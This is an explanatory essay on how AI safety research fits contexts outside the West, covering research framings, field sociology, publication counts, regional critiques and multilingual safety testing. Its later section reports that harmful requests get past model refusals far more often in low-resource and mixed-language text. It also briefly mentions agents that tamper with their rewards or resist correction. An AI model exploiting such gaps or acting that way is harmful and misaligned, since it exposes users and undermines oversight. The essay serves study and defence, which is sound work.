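# Adapting AI Safety Research to Local Contexts Outside the West

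## What a research framing is and where the prevailing AI safety framing came from

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It took shape mainly in a few English-speaking communities, and much of its best-known work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America have argued that the field's problems, vocabulary, tests and institutions often fit their local contexts poorly. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), the opening commentary of a Brookings Institution project on the subject, described a "Western-centric paradigm" that often favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities already suffer. One response is localisation, which means adapting an idea from elsewhere to local language, problems and institutions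 while keeping its core.

A research framing is the set of decisions that researchers make before they run any experiment: which problem to study, whose harm counts, what vocabulary to use, which institutions to assume exist, what standard of evidence to apply and why the problem matters. What needs changing for a local context depends on these six decisions, but few papers state them all. A team that tests "whether the model is safe" has usually made most of them already, perhaps without noticing, because it has chosen to judge the safety of the model rather than that of the hospital or ministry that uses it.

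### One chatbot, two studies

Suppose that a company offers a medical chatbot in Thailand, and that two teams set out to study its safety.

The first team starts from the model. It asks whether the chatbot could help a malicious user make a pathogen more dangerous, and whether it ever misleads a patient when it could have given the right answer. Everyone is potentially affected, since an epidemic can cross borders, and the team cares about the problem because the worst outcome would be so large. It writes about misuse, deception and safeguards, and assumes that a developer can retrain the model and that a government body has the skill to check the result. For evidence, it measures how often the model gives a dangerous reply to several thousand hostile prompts, most of them in English. Somebody then uses that figure to decide whether to release the model.

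The second team starts from a district clinic. It wants to know whether a nurse with a long queue follows the chatbot's bad advice, and whether the chatbot misinterprets symptoms that patients describe in a regional dialect. The people affected are patients with no second clinic within reach. The team writes about referrals, doses and complaints, and it cannot assume that any regulator will act on a complaint. It sits in on consultations and compares several months of referrals with those of similar clinics without the chatbot. It cares because identifiable people may be harmed this year. Its result might be a new clinic procedure or a recommendation to remove the chatbot.

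The choice of exam is also part of the framing. Okolo notes that the American bar exam has become a standard test for language models and proposes adding regional exams, such as Thailand's medical licensing examination. For a Thai hospital, that would be a better test than an American one, but it still wouldn't answer the second team's main question, because an exam doesn't involve a queue or a nurse.

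The chatbot could pass either study and fail the other. The first study concerns model risk, which arises from what a model can do, and the second concerns deployment risk, which arises from how a system interacts with the institutions and people around it. The prevailing framing of AI safety centres on frontier models and severe risks from their capabilities, so it is much closer to the first team's framing. A team's country does not determine its framing, since a laboratory in Bangkok could run the first study and a hospital in Boston could run the second.

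### From web forums to government policy

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies the sociology of this framing. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-run prospects. The paper dates the community's growth from the early 2000s and examines four sites where it sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

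They illustrate the path with an imagined American computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers posted on the same forums in her spare time. She eventually realises that the community which shaped her career is also shaping what industry, journalists and policy-makers think about AI. Money sped this up, including grants in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, a body tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which paid for many organisations and projects in the community. The exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community survived. Ahmed and colleagues write that public discussion of existential risk from AI has led policy-makers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to the community for answers. Transformer's *The perils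 of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

This history explains which questions had people and money behind them early on, but it has limits as evidence. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and leave out neighbouring ones, including the "AI ethics" researchers who stress present-day harms. A forecast of dangerous capabilities is also not false just because a small group made it.

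The AI safety field was small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists, estimates that it had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, split almost evenly between technical research and work such as policy and advocacy. The earliest organizations on its lists are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, dated to 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, dated to 2005. The author compiled the lists using web searches and an AI research tool. A reader from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the technical list omits many Chinese groups, some of which explicitly call their work AI safety, and that the method overlooks people who do such work under another name. Both objections seem right, and the second is a small example of framing, since the label used to search for a field affects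 who is counted in it.

Governments took up AI safety in earnest in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) credits that meeting with the creation of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI, in several mostly wealthy countries. Their staff typically get access to a model, sometimes before its release, test it for dangerous abilities and report what they find. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says the institutes are meant to build governments' own technical capacity to check frontier models, and notes that they can draw on national security information. Some now have "security" in their names, which Segun and colleagues treat as a narrower term than "safety". Security means protecting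 models and data against attackers, and includes using AI for cyber-defence, while safety covers any unintended harm, up to large social and economic effects. Alignment is narrower still and refers to the technical work of making a system's objectives match human intentions.

The summit era also produced a common list of risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with a secretariat drawn from the British institute and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, sorts them under three headings:

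- Malicious use: somebody deliberately turns an AI system to harmful ends.
- Malfunction: a technical shortcoming in the system causes physical, psychological, financial or other harm.
- Systemic risk: harm follows from the wider effects of AI use on society, and not only from the use of frontier models.

Both chatbot studies fit this scheme. The pathogen belongs under the first heading and the misread symptom under the second, while a health service that comes to depend on one foreign supplier belongs under the third. Segun and colleagues, writing for an African agenda, adopt the three headings unchanged and call the report the gold standard in its field. So the headings seem to suit work outside the West, and the argument is over how much attention each one gets and which cases researchers file under it. Outside participation has widened somewhat since. The *International AI Safety Report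 2026* lists reviewers absent from the first edition, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute, AI Safety Asia and the Indian industry body NASSCOM, but reviewers comment on a text whose structure others have chosen.

### Where researchers produce the work

The best recent figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. For each country, ETO's *AI safety* page counts the English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an organisation there.

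| Country | Articles | Share of all | Share of highly cited | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 39.8 |

No African or Latin American country is in the top ten. India's output grew by 1,481 per cent over the period and almost equals Britain's, but other researchers cite its articles far less. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia together account for at most about 30 per cent of the total, much less than the phrase "Anglophone field" suggests. The count leaves out work published only in other languages.

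These numbers are rough because ETO uses a deliberately broad definition of safety, its machine-learning classifier sometimes picks up the wrong articles, and some articles lack information on where their authors work. An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30 per cent, or some 13,500, were American. The later window has fewer American articles, although the same page shows American output rising by 66 per cent. The drop from 30 to 21 per cent therefore probably reflects a change in the data or the counting more than any decline in American research. In the earlier edition, safety made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research.

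Researchers who find AI safety too preoccupied with catastrophe sometimes look to work on bias and fairness as the alternative. That change of topic would not by itself change who writes the papers, because authorship in bias and fairness research is no more evenly spread across regions. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds 1,145 authors at American institutions across 389 papers on AI bias, and substantial underrepresentation of South Asia, Africa and Latin America.

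China's position also doesn't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares three decades of co-authorship and citation between countries with what chance would produce. It finds two poles, the United States and China. Britain and Germany have drawn closer only to the United States, many other European countries have drawn closer to both, and developing countries have integrated only with China. The study covers AI research in general, so safety work may follow a different pattern.

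### A literature broader than its reputation

Many critics, and some supporters, describe AI safety as the study of human extinction by superintelligent machines. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked that description against the published literature. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic work, for papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers, which they coded by risk and method.

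The papers address eight types of risk. The largest group covers noise and outliers, where models fail on corrupted or unusual inputs. Next come lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a system made a decision, and misspecification, where designers get the system's requirements wrong. Weak control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks and shifting data follow in that order. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contains the theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and the papers that discuss existential risk directly. As Kasirzadeh (2025) summarizes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

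The caricature is therefore wrong about the literature, though some of the breadth comes from how the search was done. A query that accepts any machine-learning paper with "robust" in its abstract will return work by many engineers who have never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers, and the later screening, which required a stated need for safe algorithms, removes only some of it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they excluded most preprints and company research, and all discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where Ahmed and colleagues found their community. The two studies can both be right, because one describes what peer-reviewed authors publish and the other describes a network with unusual influence on companies and governments. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so its results can't show how the field changed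 once governments began to fund it.

Covering many topics is also different from covering many settings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that contributed only to a very specific application and offered no wider lesson. This rule is reasonable for a review of general methods, but it might well have excluded the study of the Thai clinic.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest answer to how broad the field should be, which is that AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The paper notes that this definition fits poorly with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk. By that definition, both chatbot teams are doing AI safety.

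### "Western" and "Global South"

Neither label refers to a single framing. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities) its sole focus. Okolo reports that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, published a frontier safety framework in February 2025. A reader who guessed each document's priorities from its region would get them the wrong way round.

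Sources also define these regions differently. Okolo's "Global Majority" covers Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Middle East, Oceania and Central, South and Southeast Asia, and so includes Singapore. *Online Safety for All* (2025), a review of research on young people's safety online, lists Singapore among its Global North collaborators and counts China as the most prolific country in the Global South. China is also the world's second-largest producer of AI safety papers on ETO's count, so any average for "the South" depends heavily on whether China is included. Within rich countries, Okolo adds, Black, Latinx, Indigenous, disabled and poorer people also bear a disproportionate share of the harm from AI systems, and comparing regions hides them.

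Segun and colleagues concede that Africa is highly diverse in language, culture, economy and environment. They justify treating it as a unit because its countries share a colonial and postcolonial history and their governments can bargain together through the African Union. These are good reasons to speak of an African position at a summit, but they do not justify testing a chatbot in Swahili and reporting the result for speakers of Wolof.

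## The case that the prevailing framing does not fit other regions

In July 2026, at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that a system's safety would carry over from one country to the next if governments agreed on common ways to test AI, measure its risks and assign responsibility. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. She calls the risks from frontier models legitimate but argues that governments and institutes increasingly measure those risks and overlook others.

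Critics have made versions of this argument since at least 2020. It has four premises:

1. Safety work concentrates on model risk, such as whether a model can deceive people, help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or act outside human control.
2. Much of the harm from AI arises in deployment, when a system meets particular institutions and users.
3. Safety instruments such as risk tiers, transparency reports and voluntary commitments depend on working courts, regulators with real powers, reliable records and an active press.
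4. Where these are missing, a model that passes its tests can still do harm.

If the premises hold, a good test result in one country does not show that a system is safe in another, so somebody has to gather evidence where people will use the system.

The case depends mostly on the claim about instruments. Suppose a lender publishes a report showing that its credit-scoring model turns down most market traders because they have no payslips. In a country with a strong press and regulator, a journalist reads the report, the regulator opens an inquiry and a trader can sue. These institutions, in Orembo's phrase, "convert disclosure into consequences". Without them, the traders still can't borrow, even though the lender has met its duty to be transparent.

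The government safety institutes concentrate on model risk, since their agendas centre on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomy. It is harder to say the same of research as a whole, because most of the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed concern ordinary failures. But those are still failures of a technical system, and knowing how well a model performs on noisy images doesn't help anyone find out whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

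Orembo gives no counts of harm in deployment, only examples: credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system without appeals, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. She also cites the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which concluded that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South and that AI systems are least predictable in low-resource environments. The panel pointed to machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". This evidence does not establish what share of AI harm arises in deployment, so the premise can claim only that "much" of it does.

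Orembo's examples also mix two kinds of failure. The antibiotic mistranslation is the model's error, and a tester who spoke both languages could find it without visiting a clinic. The welfare system's lack of appeals is a failure of the ministry that runs it, and no test of the model would reveal it. She classifies both as deployment risk, but wider testing would help only with the mistranslation, and the ministry would have to change its procedure to fix the lack of appeals.

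### Decolonial theory and fieldwork in India

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) reached a similar position from decolonial theory in *Decolonial AI*. Two of the three worked at DeepMind in London, so part of this critique came from inside a leading AI laboratory. They use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and "algorithmic coloniality" for those patterns when they reappear in how people build and use algorithms. They distinguish algorithmic oppression (automated systems that keep one group subordinate to another), exploitation (industries that take unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised) and dispossession (rules that concentrate power or assets in a few hands). They examine these in five areas: automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished products, national AI policy and international development projects.

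Mohamed and colleagues also describe cases in which a company chooses to test products in a country because it lacks safeguards, a practice known as ethics dumping. Orembo's premises cover only exporters who overlook the missing safeguards. The main example Mohamed and colleagues give is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy. They say it tested its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and planned to use them later in American and British campaigns. The general mechanism is plausible, but the dates fit Nigeria better than Kenya, whose 2017 vote came after both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election.

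It is harder to show that colonial history explains the pattern. A company looking for cheap, unsupervised trials would go wherever regulation was weak, whether or not the place had been a colony, and the two explanations cannot be separated from the cases alone. Some of the cases also come from rich countries. The data firm Palantir ran predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and New Zealand's government first aimed its child-welfare algorithms at Māori families. The pattern seems to follow the standing of the people affected at least as closely as national borders. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against reducing experience to "West and the rest".

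In discussing AI safety, Mohamed and colleagues also criticise the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of ethical guidelines for AI that focused on autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence. They call both issues critical, but object that the drafters ignored the people who would suffer first, those in conflict zones in developing countries, and did not separate technical safety from social safety. They want technical researchers to keep questioning their own assumptions, the powerful centre to learn from the periphery ("reverse tutelage"), and communities to have the means to contest a system or reverse its use.

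*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) examines whether methods for making algorithms fair, many of which rest on American law and social categories, suit India. The five researchers, all at Google Research, interviewed 36 people with 10 to 30 years' experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, six specialised in law or public policy, five worked in science and technology studies, two in development economics, two in sociology and one in journalism. Twenty-four lived in India, nine in the United States, two in Europe and one in Southeast Asia. Each interview lasted an hour and was held by video in English. The team coded the transcripts for recurring themes and also studied news reports, policy documents and earlier research on Indian systems, starting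 with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, in 2009.

Sambasivan and colleagues start from a case in which the safeguards worked. Several American authorities and companies banned or suspended facial recognition after researchers exposed its errors. They attribute this to decades of research on measuring differences between groups, public data and freedom-of-information laws, companies that answered complaints, officials who followed technology closely, and a press that investigated the results. These conditions are close to Orembo's list of background institutions, drawn up five years earlier.

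The first of their three findings is that data in India often misrepresent the people they describe. Half the population had no internet access, women often borrowed phones, and male heads of household answered surveys on behalf of women. One interviewee had studied women who, to avoid bias in credit scoring, took out and repaid loans in the names of male relatives, so the records attributed the loans to the men.

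They also found that developers applied double standards. Interviewees said that both foreign and Indian developers treated poorer Indians as test subjects, offered them little recourse, and came mostly from privileged castes and classes. The last finding is that officials, legislators and the media wanted AI so much that public bodies adopted it early in high-stakes work, with few journalists or researchers in a position to question it.

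The premise about missing institutions needs qualifying, because India already had people who corrected mistakes, including frontline workers and local officials, and villages held public hearings to audit government records. Interviewees said that AI systems cut out the frontline workers and officials. One explained that when a central server stops somebody's welfare payment, the community doesn't know what went wrong or whom to ask. An AI system can therefore remove a safeguard that existed before it arrived, and a survey of institutions carried out before deployment would not predict this.

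Sambasivan and colleagues also conclude that localising model fairness alone "can be window dressing". A facial recognition service that police used in eight Indian states tried to reduce the bias of a Western model by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied. Even with better photographs, an innocent person the system picked out would still have needed a way to challenge the match.

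The interviews are good evidence of how harm comes about but weak evidence of how often it does. The interviewees were experts, many of whom did not belong to the communities they described, and they spoke in English, which according to the paper only a tenth of Indians understand. The researchers acknowledge their own privileged class or caste backgrounds. They did not run matching interviews about marginalised Americans, so the contrast with the West relies on other people's research. The interviews also took place before chatbots were widely used, and the conditions they describe in the Indian press may have changed since.

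### Putting numbers on the argument

Researchers who study natural disasters often write

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is how often or how severely something dangerous happens, exposure is how many people are in its way, and vulnerability is how likely those people are to be harmed. Two earthquakes of the same strength can kill very different numbers of people if one strikes a bigger town or flimsier houses.

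For a medical chatbot, hazard can be the rate of dangerous errors, exposure the number of messages, and vulnerability the share of errors that nobody catches in time. In the following example, whose figures are all invented, a health service uses one chatbot in two languages, and each error that clinicians miss harms one patient.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
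| Dangerous errors per 1,000 messages | 1 | 20 |
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share that clinicians catch | 95% | 60% |
| Patients harmed | 5 | 800 |

Speakers of language B suffer 160 times as much harm. The model makes 20 times as many dangerous errors in their language, and the remaining factor of 8 comes from the institutions, where clinicians miss 40 per cent of the errors instead of 5 per cent.

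Three teams might try to forecast the harm in language B. The first tests the chatbot only in language A, assumes that the same conditions hold everywhere, and forecasts 5 cases. The second tests it in language B but assumes that clinicians there catch as many errors as in A, and forecasts 100. The third tests it in language B, also observes what happens in the clinics, and forecasts 800. The argument therefore shows a need for local evidence beyond testing in the local language, which alone would miss 700 of the 800 cases that only observation in the clinics would reveal. Whether real models differ this much between languages has to be measured.

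The example also shows why it is often fruitless to argue over whether a harm is "really" a model risk or a deployment risk. The two factors multiply, so no single division of the blame between them is correct. If the developer first brings the error rate in language B down to that in language A, harm falls from 800 cases to 40, and better checking by clinicians then removes another 35. If the health service improves its checking first, harm falls from 800 to 100, and the better model then removes another 95. The model therefore accounts for either 760 or 95 of the 795 extra cases, depending on which repair comes first.

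The formula is easiest to use when its three factors are independent, and they may not be. Clinicians who see an error in every fifty messages may stay alert, but they may stop checking if errors fall to one in a thousand. If companies choose trial sites because safeguards there are weak, as Mohamed and colleagues argue, exposure rises where vulnerability is already high. The formula is also more useful for frequent, countable harms than for a single catastrophe or a country's slow loss of control over its health records.

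This does not mean that model risk matters less outside the West. In the invented example, the model contributes the larger factor, and a health service with few doctors might find it easier to get a better chatbot than more doctors. Weak institutions also multiply the damage from the severe risks at the centre of the prevailing framing. A pathogen made with a model's help would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce, and the disruption from a cyberattack would last longer where a ministry has no spare systems. Anyone who accepts the premise about missing institutions therefore has a reason to worry more about model risk in those places, and this reason is independent of the reply that frontier risk concerns every country.

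*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats catastrophic risk and loss of control as the main concern but takes seriously the complaint that such risks draw attention away from present harms. It finds common ground in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control through many small steps, without a sudden takeover. A ministry that hands its benefit decisions to a foreign system that none of its staff can inspect has a deployment problem today and may also be taking one of those steps.

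Strong institutions do not necessarily keep people safe either. American hospitals chose patients for extra care with an algorithm that used past health spending as a sign of need. As Mohamed and colleagues recount, it rejected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. The United States had courts, regulators and a press throughout. Those institutions made it possible for researchers to study the algorithm and publish the result, which is useful but comes after the harm.

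### Regional versions of the argument

Okolo's Brookings series gathered versions of the argument from five regions. According to its page, *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, the aim is to counter "Western-centric assumptions in AI safety". Since the series was designed to gather critics of the prevailing framing, their agreement that it fits badly is weak evidence. Their disagreements are more informative, and several appear in *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the transcript of a Brookings webinar with five contributors.

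Maia Levy Daniel's account of Latin America is the closest to Orembo's argument. She said that the region has no clear definition of AI safety, and that in its policies the term usually means duties to minimise harm and protect human rights. Levy Daniel (2025) notes in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that more and more countries there have drafted or passed AI bills, which vary in how thoroughly they address safety. In the webinar she described most of the requirements as generic, with no instructions for carrying them out. One exception she gave was a Brazilian bill that followed three years of discussion and sets out a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's impact. Public agencies use systems from the global North to automate processes that citizens cannot opt out of. On this account, much of Latin America has rules on paper but lacks the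 procedures to apply them, which is a narrower gap than a lack of courts or regulators.

Ramlal (2025) makes a broader case for the Caribbean in *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*. He begins with Creole languages, which often have no standard spelling and little digitised text. He adds that outside companies, laboratories and governments often control data from the region, that chatbots threaten jobs in its call centres, and that power cuts and hurricanes interrupt any system that depends on a connection. He would also count economic resilience and the emigration of skilled workers as AI safety issues. These are real problems for Caribbean governments, but a definition this broad does little to help safety researchers decide what to work on first.

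Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking for Oceania, rejected the prevailing framing outright. He said that AI safety should mean controlling present damage, and pointed to data centres that use as much energy as 50,000 homes and up to 6 per cent of a district's water, though he did not say where. His case does not fit the four premises, because the harm he describes comes from building and running the machines and would reach a Pacific island even if nobody there used a model.

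Jam Kraprayoon, the contributor on Southeast Asia, instead chose a frontier risk, the help that advanced models could give to cybercriminals. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already employ hundreds of thousands of people, he said, and cost Americans alone billions of dollars a year. He wanted people who know how these networks operate to help design tests for this risk, developers to make safeguards work in the region's languages, and richer countries to share defensive tools. His approach still focuses on risk from the models, and uses local knowledge to measure it better. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, also defined AI safety as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow. She added that poverty, conflict and weak state institutions affect how that harm unfolds, and warned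 that autonomous weapons would do far more damage in a region already prone to violence.

The sharpest dispute was over whether each country needs its own computing power. Ramlal and Kereopa-Yorke thought that relying on foreign models gives outsiders control over national data and over how a population sees the world. Kraprayoon doubted that every country should spend millions or billions on data centres that could be obsolete by the time they open, and suggested negotiated access and secure storage instead. Ramlal's own commentary partly supports that doubt, since he warns that such centres could divert energy and water from farming, health care and disaster preparedness.

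### Eight African framings

Africans who write about AI do not share one alternative framing either. *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), an essay by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke in Africa Is a Country, sorts the debate into eight framings and describes the strengths and blind spots of each.

| Framing | Where it appears | Whose interests come first | What it tends to miss |
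|---|---|---|---|
| African renaissance | The African Union's Continental AI Strategy | The state that plans for growth | Debt, foreign-owned infrastructure, unequal gains |
| Vulnerability | A report on AI surveillance by the civil society alliance CIVICUS | People who bear the harm | Africans who shape the technology |
| Anti-colonial | Critiques of mineral supply, data extraction and outsourced labour | Workers and communities whose labour and data enrich others | Differences within Africa, room to negotiate |
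| Sovereignty | South Africa's National Data and Cloud Computing Policy | The state that writes the rules | Reliance on foreign suppliers, states that fail their citizens |
| Ubuntu | AI ethics based on relationships and community | The person as a member of a community | Control of money, infrastructure and standards |
| Linguistic justice | Lelapa and Masakhane, which work on African languages | Speakers and language communities | Ownership of the systems |
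| Market pragmatism | The digital trade protocol of the African free trade area | Investors, firms and regulators | Labour, democratic accountability |
| Frugal innovation | Lelapa's language model InkubaLM | Local builders and entrepreneurs | The need for public investment |

Orembo's argument fits mostly within the vulnerability framing, though it also draws on linguistic justice. Nyamnjoh and Timcke call the vulnerability framing indispensable because it draws attention to rights, harm and fragile institutions, but they say it can also present Africa as a place for others to protect. In *Flows Before Borders*, Gagliardone (2026) similarly objects to conversations about AI that describe the continent by what it lacks, from capital and computing power to policy and expertise. He thinks the digital changes of the past twenty years justify a different reading.

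The objection is a fair warning to anyone who uses the premise about missing institutions. The premise concerns particular courts, regulators and newspapers, so it will be true in some African countries and false in others. Kenya's Communications Authority, for instance, runs a regulatory sandbox to supervise new AI applications. A researcher who relies on the premise should name the institution, check whether it works, and look for informal safeguards like those interviewees described in India.

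Nyamnjoh and Timcke illustrate each framing with a policy, an organisation or a line of criticism, but they do not count how often each framing occurs, so their essay cannot show which one guides most decisions. They argue that the framings overlap and borrow from one another, and that the outcome depends on which of them come to dominate.

The choice of framing affects what a research team would study about, for example, a medical chatbot for Senegal. A team concerned with linguistic justice would measure the chatbot's errors in Wolof, while one interested in frugal innovation would check whether it runs offline on a cheap phone. A team using the sovereignty framing would examine whether the health ministry can inspect the system and replace its supplier. One that started from the anti-colonial framing would find out who labelled the training data and what they earned.

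## Whether safety training and tests carry over to other languages and cultures

In the invented clinic example, a chatbot makes twenty times as many dangerous errors in one language as in another. Most measurements of real models concern a different failure, in which a model answers a harmful request that it would refuse in English. The results vary widely. When government institutes tested ten languages, the models did up to about 15 per cent worse outside English. In a test of four West African languages, models refused such requests roughly half as often as in English.

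Models refuse harmful requests largely because of safety training. After training a model on a large body of text, a developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with acceptable replies, and on the choices of human graders who compare its answers. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) report in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that most of the data for this second stage centres on English or Chinese. They also examined 24 leading models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

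### Why a refusal may not carry over

To refuse a request in Hausa that it reliably refuses in English, a model has to understand Hausa, and it has probably read very little of it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that even French, which developers consider well supplied with text, makes up only 4.3 per cent of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a vast copy of the public web.

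A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that this is mainly what goes wrong in languages with little data. In these languages, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even in several cases where the model seldom refused, although the signal was weaker than in languages with more data. The models also kept answering harmless requests, so they had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions. If this is right, a developer working in Hausa may only have to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, rather than teach the model about harm again. Yong and colleagues note that training to reduce toxic or biased output carries over to other languages fairly well, while training to refuse does not, and researchers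 can't yet fully explain the difference.

A developer who wants Hausa examples can translate English ones, but translation can introduce errors. Canadian staff who prepared Cantonese prompts for Vij and colleagues found that the translation software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin. Their Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from the language people might type to a chatbot. A correctly translated prompt can also fail as a test in another country. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse a Cantonese speaker in Toronto.

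Many people mix languages within a sentence, as speakers of Hindi and English do every day, but training examples and tests usually use only one language. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, summarise four studies by their own research group. In one, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in English, about 69 per cent in mixed-language text, and over 90 per cent in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The weakness also appeared in ordinary users' writing. The group's repair recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety, which would still leave a success rate of about 21 per cent, more than double the English figure.

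Finally, somebody has to recognise a harm before developers can train a model against it. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in Southeast Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who seems to have abandoned their culture for a Western one. A grader in Ohio would probably miss the insult. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, a 2024 paper that Yong and colleagues cite, calls such harms local, because people need to know a particular culture or history to recognise them. It contrasts them with global harms, such as help with a murder, which people almost anywhere would recognise. A translated test can measure how well a model handles global harms in another language, but it will miss any local harm that the English original did not contain. The Eliot prompt shows that the boundary is not sharp, since most countries prohibit copyright infringement but what counts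 as infringement depends on local law.

### How much of the research covers other languages

Yong and colleagues, of Brown University and Cohere Labs, the research arm of a company that builds multilingual models, also counted safety papers. They searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main academic body for language technology. They read nearly 300 papers, discarded 28 per cent as irrelevant, and recorded the topic and languages of the rest, a little over 200. When pairs of annotators labelled the same samples of 20 papers, they mostly agreed.

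English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Arabic, Spanish, Swahili and Telugu appeared mainly in papers that compared many languages, and Afrikaans appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages. The imbalance was largest in research on jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and on alignment. Every paper on another language named that language, but just over half of the English-only papers never mentioned English, so their readers could easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

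The count is incomplete. The search left out the big machine-learning conferences, and it would miss researchers who study offensive language in Nepali but may never use the word "safety". A similar search missed some Chinese groups in the count of the field's staff. Counting papers also shows only how much attention researchers give a topic, not how badly any model behaves in Nepali.

For that purpose, Yong and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a model's lowest score as well as its average across languages. They illustrate this with harmlessness scores from an earlier study of ten languages, in which a higher score is safer:

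| Model | English | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

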